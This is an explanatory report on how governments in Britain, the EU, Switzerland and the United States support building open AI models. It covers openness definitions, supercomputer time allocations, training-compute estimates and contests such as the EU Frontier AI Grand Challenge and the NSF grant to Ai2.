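# Government support for building and testing open AI models

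## What open AI models are and why governments support them

An open AI model is one that its developer has put online for anyone to download, run and change. With services such as ChatGPT, the model stays on the company's machines and users send it requests. Since about 2021, researchers, volunteers and companies have published a very large number of open models, and several governments now support this work. "Open" can mean anything from a single file of numbers to a complete record of how the model was made, and the case for public support depends a good deal on how much the developer releases.

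A language model consists of a mathematical structure, called its architecture, and many learned numbers, called its weights, which determine its output for a given input. The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss public model, has about 70 billion weights. A training program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its task well. After that, anyone who has the weights, the architecture and a short program to run them together can use the model without the training data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private.

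### How developers make a model

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and divided the work into pre-training, post-training and reuse after release.

Pre-training takes the most computing power. The developer collects and cleans an enormous body of text, chooses an architecture, and trains a model from scratch on the text until it has learned grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights, known as checkpoints. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a passage of text but does not yet follow instructions well.

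In post-training, the developer trains the base model on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, then has people compare its answers and trains it towards the ones they prefer. The developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Release is a smaller step, in which the developer uploads the files to a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts about two million models. Other people then fine-tune the model for a language or a profession, store its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a cheaper machine, or use its outputs to train a smaller model.

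### What a download allows

A customer of a closed service sends text and reads the reply, within the settings the developer offers. Someone who has the weights can run the model on a computer with no internet connection, so that no outside company sees the data. They can also retrain the model and measure what happens inside it as it produces an answer. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT (2025), suggested uses of this kind when it planned year-long fellowships for building open-source AI tools in government. Its suggestions included translation for national security work, where documents must never leave secure systems, and assistants for emergency responders that keep working when the power or the network fails.

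Users can also keep a downloaded copy of an open model permanently, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it, raise its price or retire it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) lists the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the properties that set open models apart. Both properties may appeal to a hospital, and also to someone who wants to remove the model's safeguards.

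### Open-weight and open-source models

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the settled definition of "open source" for ordinary software. Programmers change a program by editing its source code, so a developer who publishes the code under an open licence gives others what they need to change it. But nobody can read an AI model's weights and see how to improve them, so in 2024 the Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0. As with open-source software, anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

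The last requirement does not oblige developers to publish all their training data, and people in the field have argued about that more than about anything else in the definition. In the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the duty depends on what the law permits. Developers must publish data that anyone may copy and reshare. For data that others can inspect online or buy, they must say where to get it. For data that nobody may share, such as patient records, they must give a description detailed enough that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own files. Critics wanted all training data published without exception. The Initiative answered that this would limit open-source AI to what developers can train on open data alone, which would exclude most of medicine. That is a reasonable answer, but it means outsiders must take the description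 of the private data on trust.

White and colleagues chose grades over a single line. Their framework names 17 components of a model release and sorts them into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below. Class III, Open Model, is the entry level. Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code. Class I, Open Science, adds the data and the record of training. In the Open Source Initiative's checklist, which maps its definition onto the framework, the requirements cut across the classes:

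| What the developer publishes | Class III | Class II | Class I | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final weights | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Test results and model card (a short account of the model's uses and limits) | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Training code and code for running the model | – | Required | Required | Required |
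| Test code and test data | – | Required | Required | Optional |
| Code for preparing the training data | – | – | Required | Required |
| Training data | Summary only | Summary only | Required | Required where shareable, otherwise a detailed account |
| Checkpoints from during training | – | – | Required | Optional |

A developer could therefore meet the definition without publishing a model card, which White and colleagues require even for Class III, their lowest level, and could withhold private data that Class I requires. BLOOM, a model that more than 1,000 contributors built using a French public supercomputer, meets neither standard because its licence forbids certain uses. Many open-weight models do not reach even Class III, because their licences also restrict use or because they lack documentation.

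Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current and very capable open-weight model. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that it scored 88.3 on a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for. There are open releases beyond those sixteen, though, and the same edition opens by praising a Swiss consortium that published its weights, data and training code.

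That consortium's model, Apertus, is a current example of an open-source model. The Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS, 2026) released version 1.5 in July with the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the team continued pre-training the earlier version on another 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. The weights, data and training details are public, but the technical report and intermediate checkpoints were due some weeks later, so Apertus 1.5 was not quite a complete Class I release on the day it came out. Olmo 3, from the American research institute Ai2 (2025), is another model of this kind, published with its whole training set of 5.9 trillion tokens.

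### Who the community is

Volunteers have built some of the best-known open models. EleutherAI, which began as a grassroots group, made the Pythia models and widely used testing software. Marin, a newer project, does its research in public from the start and reviews proposed changes the way open-source programmers do. Universities and public laboratories also form consortia to build models, as in Switzerland. But most open models come from start-ups and large companies, and Linåker and colleagues found that these companies usually develop a model privately and involve others only once it is finished.

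The millions of people who adapt finished models are by far the largest group. They behave more like a crowd than like the maintainers of a software project. Earlier research that Linåker and colleagues review found that users gather around each new model and soon move on to the next. They also concentrate heavily on a few models. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), so a few developers' decisions about data and training carry over into a vast number of adapted versions.

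Government support for open AI sometimes also extends to applications. The UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) announces computing time for teams from a hackathon whose winning entries were all applications. One helps Londoners find the nearest library or polling station, and another looks for patients who have been overlooked on hospital waiting lists. Developers can build such tools on an existing model, and supporting this work costs much less than supporting pre-training.

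### The reasons for public support

The strongest argument for full openness comes from research. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* called open models essential for academic work because rigorous experiments often need both the weights and the training data. For example, a researcher has to search the training data to find out whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it before. Weights alone are enough for studying how a finished model represents ideas internally, or how it responds to further training. The ATOM Project, a campaign for "American Truly Open Models", argues that Chinese institutions working on open models have ample computing power, and that American research will lag behind until the United States and its partners pay to train more open models and share how they did it.

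The market has little to offer speakers of small languages. Mozilla gives the example of te reo Māori, for which a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds its own speech models. In *Apertus*, Schulthess, Hoefler and colleagues (2026) set out to correct several failings of existing open models, including their poor representation of the world's languages. A community can fine-tune somebody else's open-weight model, but it starts from whatever that developer chose to put into pre-training. The Māori broadcaster does not want its own material to be fully open, and its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The Open Source Initiative had a similar situation in mind when it allowed some data to stay private.

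Governments in Europe and the United States worry about depending on foreign AI suppliers, though not the same ones. CSCS describes Apertus as a step towards "sovereign" AI, an alternative to commercial services. Alford (2026), in *Open Source AI Builder Pack*, a British government post, objects to the idea that AI must come from "a few places" and "a few companies". American advocates are concerned about China. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, write that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and give no source for the figure, but Mozilla's data also show heavy use of Chinese open models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and seven of those eight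 were Chinese.

Once a government has downloaded a Chinese open model, nobody in Beijing can switch it off, so open weights from any country address the fear of losing access. The government still depends on the developer for the next version, and on the choices the developer made in building this one. The Action Plan addresses those choices by calling for leading open models "founded on American values". Users can inspect the choices properly only when the data and code are public too.

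Competition and lower costs are the most widely supported reasons for developing open models. In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative joined the Open Forum for AI in calling on the United States to develop more of them. The Open Forum for AI (2025) is a university-led group under Carnegie Mellon that includes the open-source offices of George Washington University and Georgia Tech, and the Initiative leads its policy work. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) cites competition, local control and lower costs as reasons. The joint statement calls for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" and for new partners from industry, universities and government. Releasing a model's weights provides these benefits even if no data is released, and the statement supports open-weight and open-source models together. A month earlier, the Initiative alone had taken a stricter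 position, warning that people who have only the weights may be unable to fully audit, adapt, improve or secure a system.

Companies also make the economic case. By early August, more than 270 had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in open models because they sell the chips and cloud services on which people run them. Still, open models are cheaper. Mozilla puts the best one three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. However, list prices exclude the work of running a model oneself. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, infrastructure or computing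 costs were the most commonly named challenge with open models, cited by 27%, and open models reached production less often than closed ones.

The same letter's signatories argue that outside scrutiny makes AI safer, because many researchers can look for weaknesses that a closed developer might miss or keep quiet about. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release. Ukraine's government, in a contribution to a Tony Blair Institute publication, similarly argues that officials who rely on AI in defence, health care and public administration need to see inside it. Outsiders who have the weights can attack a model, test it without limits and examine its internals. Tracing a fault or a bias to its source usually also requires the data and the training code.

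Companies already give away very good weights, so none of these arguments is enough by itself to justify public funding. Two further facts strengthen the case. First, open models handle about 20% of usage but bring in only 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited by the Open Source Initiative, so their builders see little of the value they create. Second, a model with an open-source licence can remain out of reach for most people because the data, machines and expertise are elsewhere, as the UN University's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, observes in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Governments have responded with computing time on public machines, money for builders, help with testing, and lighter rules for open releases.

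## How public supercomputer time reaches open-model builders

Training a language model takes hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and few universities or small companies can afford them. Governments therefore build supercomputers and give away time on them. They count that time in GPU-hours, so a team that runs 100 GPUs for ten hours uses 1,000 GPU-hours.

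Britain's programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), has two machines: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia processors, and Zenith in Cambridge, which comes from a partnership with the chip maker AMD. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body with 37 participating states, provides time on supercomputers that include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, JUPITER in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads, distributes time on machines at universities and national laboratories, along with credits from private companies.

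### From application to access

Applicants nearly always need the backing of an organisation. For the British small-business route, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* requires the project lead to have a contract with a registered UK company. NAIRR accepts only institutional email addresses, and everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. A loose group of volunteers, such as EleutherAI in its early days, would have to find a university or company to apply on its behalf. Access is easier for established companies. The French cloud company OVHcloud trained its first language model with about €7 million worth of hours on three public supercomputers, according to Telecompaper's *OVHcloud moves up AI value chain with launch of first in-house LLM*.

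Small requests get a quick check. On the British small-business route, which offers 20,000 GPU-hours, an official asks whether the project is in scope, whether the machine would add value and whether anyone has raised compliance concerns. The team should have access within two weeks. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers start-ups and small companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval in four working days. Beginners can get a smaller amount in two working days.

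Larger requests go through a competition. In UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), applicants could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, out of about 8 million available. They had to show ambition or novelty, earlier experience with GPUs, a need for more of them, and a plan for handling ethical issues. Each applicant also reviews up to five rival proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers and, if there are not enough hours for all the good ones, chooses among them partly by lottery.

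The British call favours uses of AI in science, such as fusion, medicine and materials, and openness is not among its criteria, so the builders of an open general-purpose language model would have to present it as a tool for discovery. NAIRR's priorities suit such builders better, since they include "creating or developing open-source AI tools, models, datasets, and methods", according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). Applicants to NAIRR write up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read. A committee with a member from every provider then matches successful projects to machines, and may reduce a request or move it to different hardware. The decision can take three months, and setting up an account another one to three weeks.

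Businesses that win time in the British open access call, unlike universities, must also spend their own money on the project, because the free hours count as a subsidy. For a small company developing a product, the hours may make up at most 45% of the project's eligible costs. Such a company receiving £45,000 worth of computing must therefore find at least another £55,000 for costs such as staff and software.

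Once a project starts, the operator controls how fast the project can use its hours. UKRI sets usage quotas on large awards so that one team does not crowd out the others, and it may pause any project for urgent national work. On an earlier British route, UKRI held back most of an award until the team had shown that its program ran properly at scale. Trial grants now serve a similar purpose. Newcomers to AIRR can ask for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and NAIRR offers start-up projects of up to three months for testing code and measuring its running time.

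In return for the time, NAIRR requires teams to make their research products openly available and to file progress reports. The other two programmes ask for less. EuroHPC JU expects users to acknowledge the machine in publications, contribute to events and submit a final report. University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which sets the grant terms for Isambard-AI, says users should make every reasonable effort to share useful results with the public, but whoever creates the work owns it. It also rules out research for commercial gain, a restriction that is hard to reconcile with today's route for small businesses and probably reflects the machine's original academic purpose. Neither the European nor the British conditions oblige a team to release its weights, so a public grant produces an open model only if the team chooses to make one or a particular fund asks for it.

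Unused hours normally expire. The small British awards last three months, and UKRI extends them only in exceptional circumstances. A business that has used more than 90% of its hours may ask once, before the award ends, for another 50%. NAIRR research projects have up to 12 months and can apply for supplements. After that, a team must submit a new proposal or pay for commercial computing.

### What the UK Builder Fund offers

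The Open-Source AI Builder Fund of June 2026 sets aside 160,000 AIRR GPU-hours for selected teams from a government and Nvidia hackathon. The teams must be building open-source tools, have a credible plan for continuing after the event, and pass UKRI's eligibility checks.

Alford writes that individual projects will receive "between 10-20k of this fund" but does not give a unit. The figures are almost certainly GPU-hours, because the fund itself is in GPU-hours, Alford lists a cash stipend separately with a pound sign, and 10,000 and 20,000 are the sizes of AIRR's ordinary small awards. Awards of £10,000 to £20,000 would also be oddly small. DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) puts the value of the 160,000 hours at just over £500,000, or about £3 an hour, so those awards would buy only 3,200 to 6,400 hours, well below the 10,000 a first-time user can request. If the figures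 are GPU-hours, the fund would support between 8 and 16 projects.

### What a given number of hours can train

A common formula estimates how much computation a training run needs:

C = 6ND

C is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters, here meaning the weights, and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes roughly four more, for a total of about six operations per weight for every token.

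Take a Builder Fund award of 15,000 GPU-hours. A modern processor can do about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations in an hour, so the award provides:

15,000 × 1.4 × 10^18 = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

A model with 13 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens would need the same amount:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (270 × 10^9) = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The hourly figure assumes a processor of the Nvidia H100 generation, like those in Isambard-AI, running at about 40% of its theoretical speed. Processors lose the rest mainly by waiting for data from memory or from one another. The estimate also assumes that every hour goes into one successful run and that the model uses all its weights for each token. For some newer models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, N should count only the active ones.

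The split between model size and text follows an older rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now often train smaller models on much more text because small models are cheaper to run. The same 15,000 hours could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens. How a developer cuts text into tokens also has a small effect on the computation needed. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium that builds open models, tested two of its own methods on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages. One needed 2.12 tokens per word and the other 2.31, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026), so the first would take about 8% less computation for the same text.

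A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 270 billion tokens would be far behind current open models, most of which were trained on trillions. But the hackathon teams are building applications, so they can adapt an existing model. By the same formula, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes three to four GPU-hours. A Builder Fund award is enough for many such runs.

### OpenEuroLLM

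OpenEuroLLM brings together 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres to build open models for all the official EU languages. Jan Hajič at Charles University in Prague coordinates the project. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* puts its EU funding at €20.65 million. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it had received over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. It was the first AI project to get this "strategic" access at several EuroHPC centres. At the British price of £3 per GPU-hour, the time would be worth about £30 million. Older processors are cheaper, but even at half that price the hours would be worth nearly as much as the EU funding.

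The consortium spent its first year mostly on preparation, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). Working with another European project, it released small reference models in various languages, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, so that researchers could compare languages on equal terms. It also trained a range of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each to find out how much of each language to include in the training data. By the formula, training each of these models takes about 34,000 GPU-hours on H100-class processors, more than twice the 15,000-hour award above. The consortium also produced datasets, including artificial text for languages with too little existing text, and stored shared copies on several supercomputers.

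In March 2026 the OpenEuroLLM consortium planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model by the summer. It released the model, Prelude 9B, some months late, on 2 December, with 9.095 billion parameters. The consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 of Leonardo's processors. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the model ranks among the strongest of the open models tested on multilingual benchmarks and is broadly competitive in English with other fully open models of similar size. The consortium chose the comparison models itself. About 80% of the training data is English, mathematics and code, and the rest is divided among some 34 other languages.

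Prelude is a base model, and the consortium warns against using it as a chatbot. A post-trained version should follow within weeks. The weights, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Outsiders cannot yet repeat the whole training run because the consortium is still preparing the data from the last phase, which covered about 2 trillion tokens, according to GeekRadar.

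The formula gives about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Prelude, or 390,000 GPU-hours on H100-class processors. The table compares several public allocations on that basis.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | Prelude-sized training runs |
|---|---|---|
| One UK Builder Fund project | 10,000–20,000 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Example application for NAIRR | 50,000 | 0.13 |
| The whole UK Builder Fund | 160,000 | 0.4 |
| Largest award in the UK open access call | 1.4 million | 3.6 |
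| OpenEuroLLM's strategic access | Over 10 million | About 26 |

The last row is too generous because Leonardo's processors are older A100s. At half the speed of an H100, they would have needed about 780,000 GPU-hours to train Prelude, or roughly a month on 1,024 processors. That is still less than a tenth of the consortium's allocation, yet Hajič said in March that getting enough computing time for the final models remained a significant challenge. The size of the consortium's next model, 32 billion parameters, helps explain why. If it trains on as much text as Prelude, it will need about 2.7 million GPU-hours at Leonardo's speed, not counting the experiments beforehand.

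The British government also offers start-ups backed by its £500 million Sovereign AI fund up to 1 million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The maximum award is more than six times the entire Builder Fund.

### The American programme

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money pays for coordination, a single national portal and user support, while the machines belong to other programmes. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The NSF is also starting a $100 million programme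 of regional computing hubs, initially ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

The guidance sets no standard grant for research projects, and applicants estimate their own needs. The nearest it comes to a typical request is an example that Michael and Middelkoop (2025) rate as excellent in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. The team plans 200 training runs and requests 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on a different type of chip, based on an earlier run that took about 500 hours on an A100. Reviewers like this kind of arithmetic, and Michael and Middelkoop list its absence among the common weaknesses of proposals. The example shows how to justify a request, but it can't be used to estimate the average request size.

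NAIRR suits experiments better than training a large model from scratch. In January 2026, its federally supported GPU systems included about 1,360 H100-generation processors across five sites, a quarter of the number in Isambard-AI. The largest site had 608, fewer than the 1,024 processors that OpenEuroLLM used at once.

### Where the estimate breaks down

An allocation of 15,000 GPU-hours rarely delivers the full 2.1 × 10^22 operations, partly because of the hardware. Some machines on NAIRR's list still use Nvidia's V100, whose peak speed is about an eighth of an H100's. The list also includes several unusual AI chips that need their own software. AIRR and EuroHPC both combine Nvidia machines with AMD ones, and a program written for one may need work before it runs well on the other. In Michael and Middelkoop's example, the team needs an A100 or H100 for part of its work because older processors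 cannot run a particular technique. OpenEuroLLM spent part of its first year on software that works across several supercomputers, so it would not depend on any one of them.

Waiting for computer time can harm a project more than slow processors do. OpenEuroLLM had been running for most of a year when it received its 10 million hours. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives review times of four to six months for the largest scientific requests, with only two deadlines a year. An open model can fall behind newer ones in that time. The faster routes offer too few hours for serious pre-training.

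Short grants create the opposite problem. A business with 20,000 hours and three months to use them has to keep about nine processors busy day and night. It cannot delay the start once UKRI has made the award, so a team that finds a fault in its data in the second week loses part of its three months fixing it. Developers who build open models in their spare time would find this especially hard.

Runs also fail, and the formula doesn't account for that. A hardware fault may waste little computing time if the team saves its work often. OpenEuroLLM recorded a checkpoint of Prelude every 2,400 training steps, or about 20 billion tokens. At Leonardo's speed, a crash just before the next checkpoint would have wasted around 1,600 GPU-hours, or an hour and a half on 1,024 processors. The same loss would use up about a tenth of a 15,000-hour award. An error in the data or settings is worse, because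 the team may have to start over. A careful applicant would keep a large part of the allocation for tests and repeats, and plan a smaller model than the formula allows.

### Running the model afterwards

Public programmes offer much less support for a model after training. The British small-business route covers research and development before a product reaches the market, and its three-month time limit rules out a lasting service. One GPU running all year uses 8,760 GPU-hours, so without that limit 20,000 GPU-hours could keep a modest public service going for more than two years. At £3 an hour, a year on one GPU would cost about £26,000. The Builder Pack's cash stipend is £10,000, shared among several teams.

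NAIRR does help with running costs, though often through companies. In another of Michael and Middelkoop's example applications, the applicant requests $16,000 of credits so that a scientific data portal with about a million monthly users can answer questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model. Public money or donated credits can therefore support the use of closed models, even though NAIRR lists open-source AI among its priorities.

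European governments plan to fill the gap. EuroHPC wants several "gigafactories" that would run very large models as well as train them. Each would have more than 100,000 processors and cost €4–5 billion. Until such capacity exists, the builders of a public model need a university, company or government department willing to host the model.

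## Contests, grants and state laboratory programmes

The computing programmes in Britain, Europe and the United States mostly support projects that developers propose. A government that wants a particular model must also decide who will build it. The European Union held a contest with a single winner, the US National Science Foundation made a large grant to one non-profit institute, and the US Department of Energy paired its laboratories with a start-up and asked outsiders to contribute.

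### The EU's contest for a frontier model

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge opened in February 2026. Entrants had to propose a general-purpose model with at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform leading systems on a range of tasks, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The other members include two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's applied research organisation. The model should have about 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026).

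Few developers could enter the Frontier AI grand challenge. Cineca, the Italian computing centre that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, set out the conditions in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). A private company had to lead each bid, and universities could join only as partners. The industrial partners had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Applicants also had to show that they had already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters.

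These rules excluded most developers of open models in Europe. Charles University coordinates OpenEuroLLM, whose largest released model has 9 billion parameters. The Apertus team works at Swiss public institutions, outside the EU, and its larger model has 70 billion parameters. BLOOM, with 176 billion, was large enough, but its volunteers would have needed an EU-controlled company to lead their bid.

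A small company could lead a bid, and a trade association for such companies advertised the contest to its members in DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. The association described the condition more loosely, as a track record in large-scale models. But a company without a 100-billion-parameter model would have had to train one before applying. At 20 tokens per parameter, the computation comes to:

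6 × (100 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 860,000 GPU-hours on H100-class processors, or £2.6 million at the British price, and more than five times the whole UK Builder Fund.

There is a case for the rule, because faults in very large training runs often appear only at full scale, and a team that has never managed one could waste a year of public computing time. With a single prize, the Commission also had no second team to fall back on. But it could have given several teams a short trial and then kept the best. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is doing something similar in its Next Frontier AI contest, which has three stages over 24 months. It offers up to ten teams as much as €3 million each in the first stage and is looking for new approaches rather than larger versions of existing models.

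Domyn met the size condition easily. Its earlier models include ones with 355 billion and 263 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The company sells proprietary AI systems to banks, governments and heavy industry, so it can use what it learns from EUROPA in its own business. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said in the company's announcement (Domyn, 2026) that developing the expertise and infrastructure was even more important than the model itself. If he is right, the contest's main benefit will go to the winner, unless the consortium also publishes its methods.

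### What 2.5% of EuroHPC can train

The Commission gave the award as a percentage, but a rough conversion into GPU-hours is possible. JUPITER has about 24,000 processors of the H100 generation. Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 together add the equivalent of roughly 16,000 more, after an adjustment for their older or different chips. If all 40,000 ran for a year, 2.5% of their time would be:

40,000 × 8,760 × 0.025 = 8.8 million GPU-hours

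At 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, this provides about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the level at which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk. The true figure could be half as much, because host countries keep a share of the machines' time and the percentage may apply only to EuroHPC's part.

If EUROPA used all 500 billion of its parameters for every token, the award would cover training on only about 4 trillion tokens, less than half of what Prelude 9B received. The Commission therefore encouraged a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model's weights into many groups and uses a small component to send each token to a few of them. If a tenth of EUROPA's weights were active for each token, the same computing time would cover about 40 trillion tokens. The consortium can therefore train a model of the required size well, even if tests and failed runs use up many hours.

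The 400-billion-parameter minimum is a weak test of quality, because a developer can add groups of weights to a mixture-of-experts model without adding much computation per token. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in ability. The size is also no longer unusual, since Arcee AI, an American start-up, has already built an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters.

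The conditions on openness are weaker than the Commission's phrase "open-source" suggests. According to Cineca's summary, entrants had to follow open science principles, "including open weights and architecture", which does not mention training data or code. EUROPA could satisfy that wording with an open-weight model that falls well short of the Open Source AI Definition, even if the consortium releases it under the open-source licence it has promised.

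The consortium's main model does not exist yet. 葉 reports that on 20 October Domyn released a much smaller model of its own, Domyn Edge, which has 4 billion parameters and which it trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. By the formula, the training took about 220,000 GPU-hours on H100-class processors, or a fortieth of the estimated award for EUROPA. Domyn has shown that it can complete a long run on one of the public machines, but EUROPA will be far harder to train.

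### An earlier contest for small companies

The Commission announced the winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge in 2024. Only small and medium-sized companies established in the EU could apply, and each had to apply alone, according to AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge*. Universities, research centres, charities and consortia could not enter. Applicants needed experience with large-scale models, but they did not need to have built one of a particular size.

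Proposals from 94 companies competed for four prizes, each consisting of €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on the LUMI or Leonardo supercomputers. The winners were Lingua Custodia in France, Textgain in Belgium, Unbabel in Portugal and Tilde in Latvia, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. EuroHPC then allocated 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5 to the fifth-ranked company, Multiverse Computing in Spain. Each company had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters.

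The computing time in the Commission's first contest was generous for a small company. Two million hours on Leonardo are equivalent to about 1 million hours on newer processors, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on nearly 8 trillion tokens. A winner could instead have trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and so qualified for the Commission's later contest. But a company that did only what the first contest asked for would have had a 30-billion-parameter model and been ineligible for the second.

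The publishing requirement was also light. Winners could either release their model under a licence that CORDIS calls open-source or keep the weights private and publish only their findings. The licence could forbid commercial use, which the Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow. Tilde did more than required when it released TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, in September 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use.

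### A grant to one institute

The NSF chose a single builder, Ai2, for its largest investment in open models. Ai2, the Seattle institute that makes the Olmo models, leads the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project. The NSF is contributing $75 million and the chip maker Nvidia $77 million, in a partnership the NSF announced in August 2025. Ai2 is to build models that handle images as well as text and are trained on scientific data and literature. Researchers would use them to analyse results, write code, produce charts and connect new findings to earlier work.

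The NSF is funding the model through a programme for research infrastructure, such as instruments shared by many laboratories, that is too expensive for an ordinary grant but too small to be a national facility. The agency argues that university laboratories can no longer afford to create powerful models or study them properly, which limits the questions they can ask. The money also supports research teams at four universities, in Washington state, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico.

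The NSF promised a "fully open suite" of models without listing what Ai2 must publish, so Ai2's own practice is the best guide to what the phrase means. Ai2 uses the phrase for releases such as Olmo 3, which include the training data, code and checkpoints as well as the weights. If OMAI's models are released the same way, they will be much more open than the EU contest requires, and close to the top class in White and colleagues' framework.

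Full openness may be difficult for a science model. Publishers own the copyright in much of the scientific literature, and a developer that publishes all its training data cannot include articles it has no right to share. Ai2 will have to leave out some of the best material or negotiate permission to publish it. A developer that releases only weights is less constrained, because it can train on licensed papers and keep the copies private. OMAI will show how much scientific ability, if any, a model loses when all its training data must be published.

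Ai2 released Olmo 3 about three months after the award, too soon for the grant to have contributed much. The model still gives a sense of what the money can buy. Training its 32-billion-parameter version on 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 810,000 GPU-hours on H100-class processors. At the British price, that is about £2.4 million, a small part of the $152 million total. Much of a model's cost goes to staff, data, post-training and unpublished experiments, which a free allocation of computing time does not cover.

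The NSF's choice gives one experienced team several kinds of support for long enough to improve a series of models. It also makes the programme depend on that team's judgement. If Ai2 picks a poor design or loses its leading researchers, no rival in the programme can take over. Because Ai2 publishes everything, another institute could start from its data and code, which would limit the damage.

### The energy laboratories as convener

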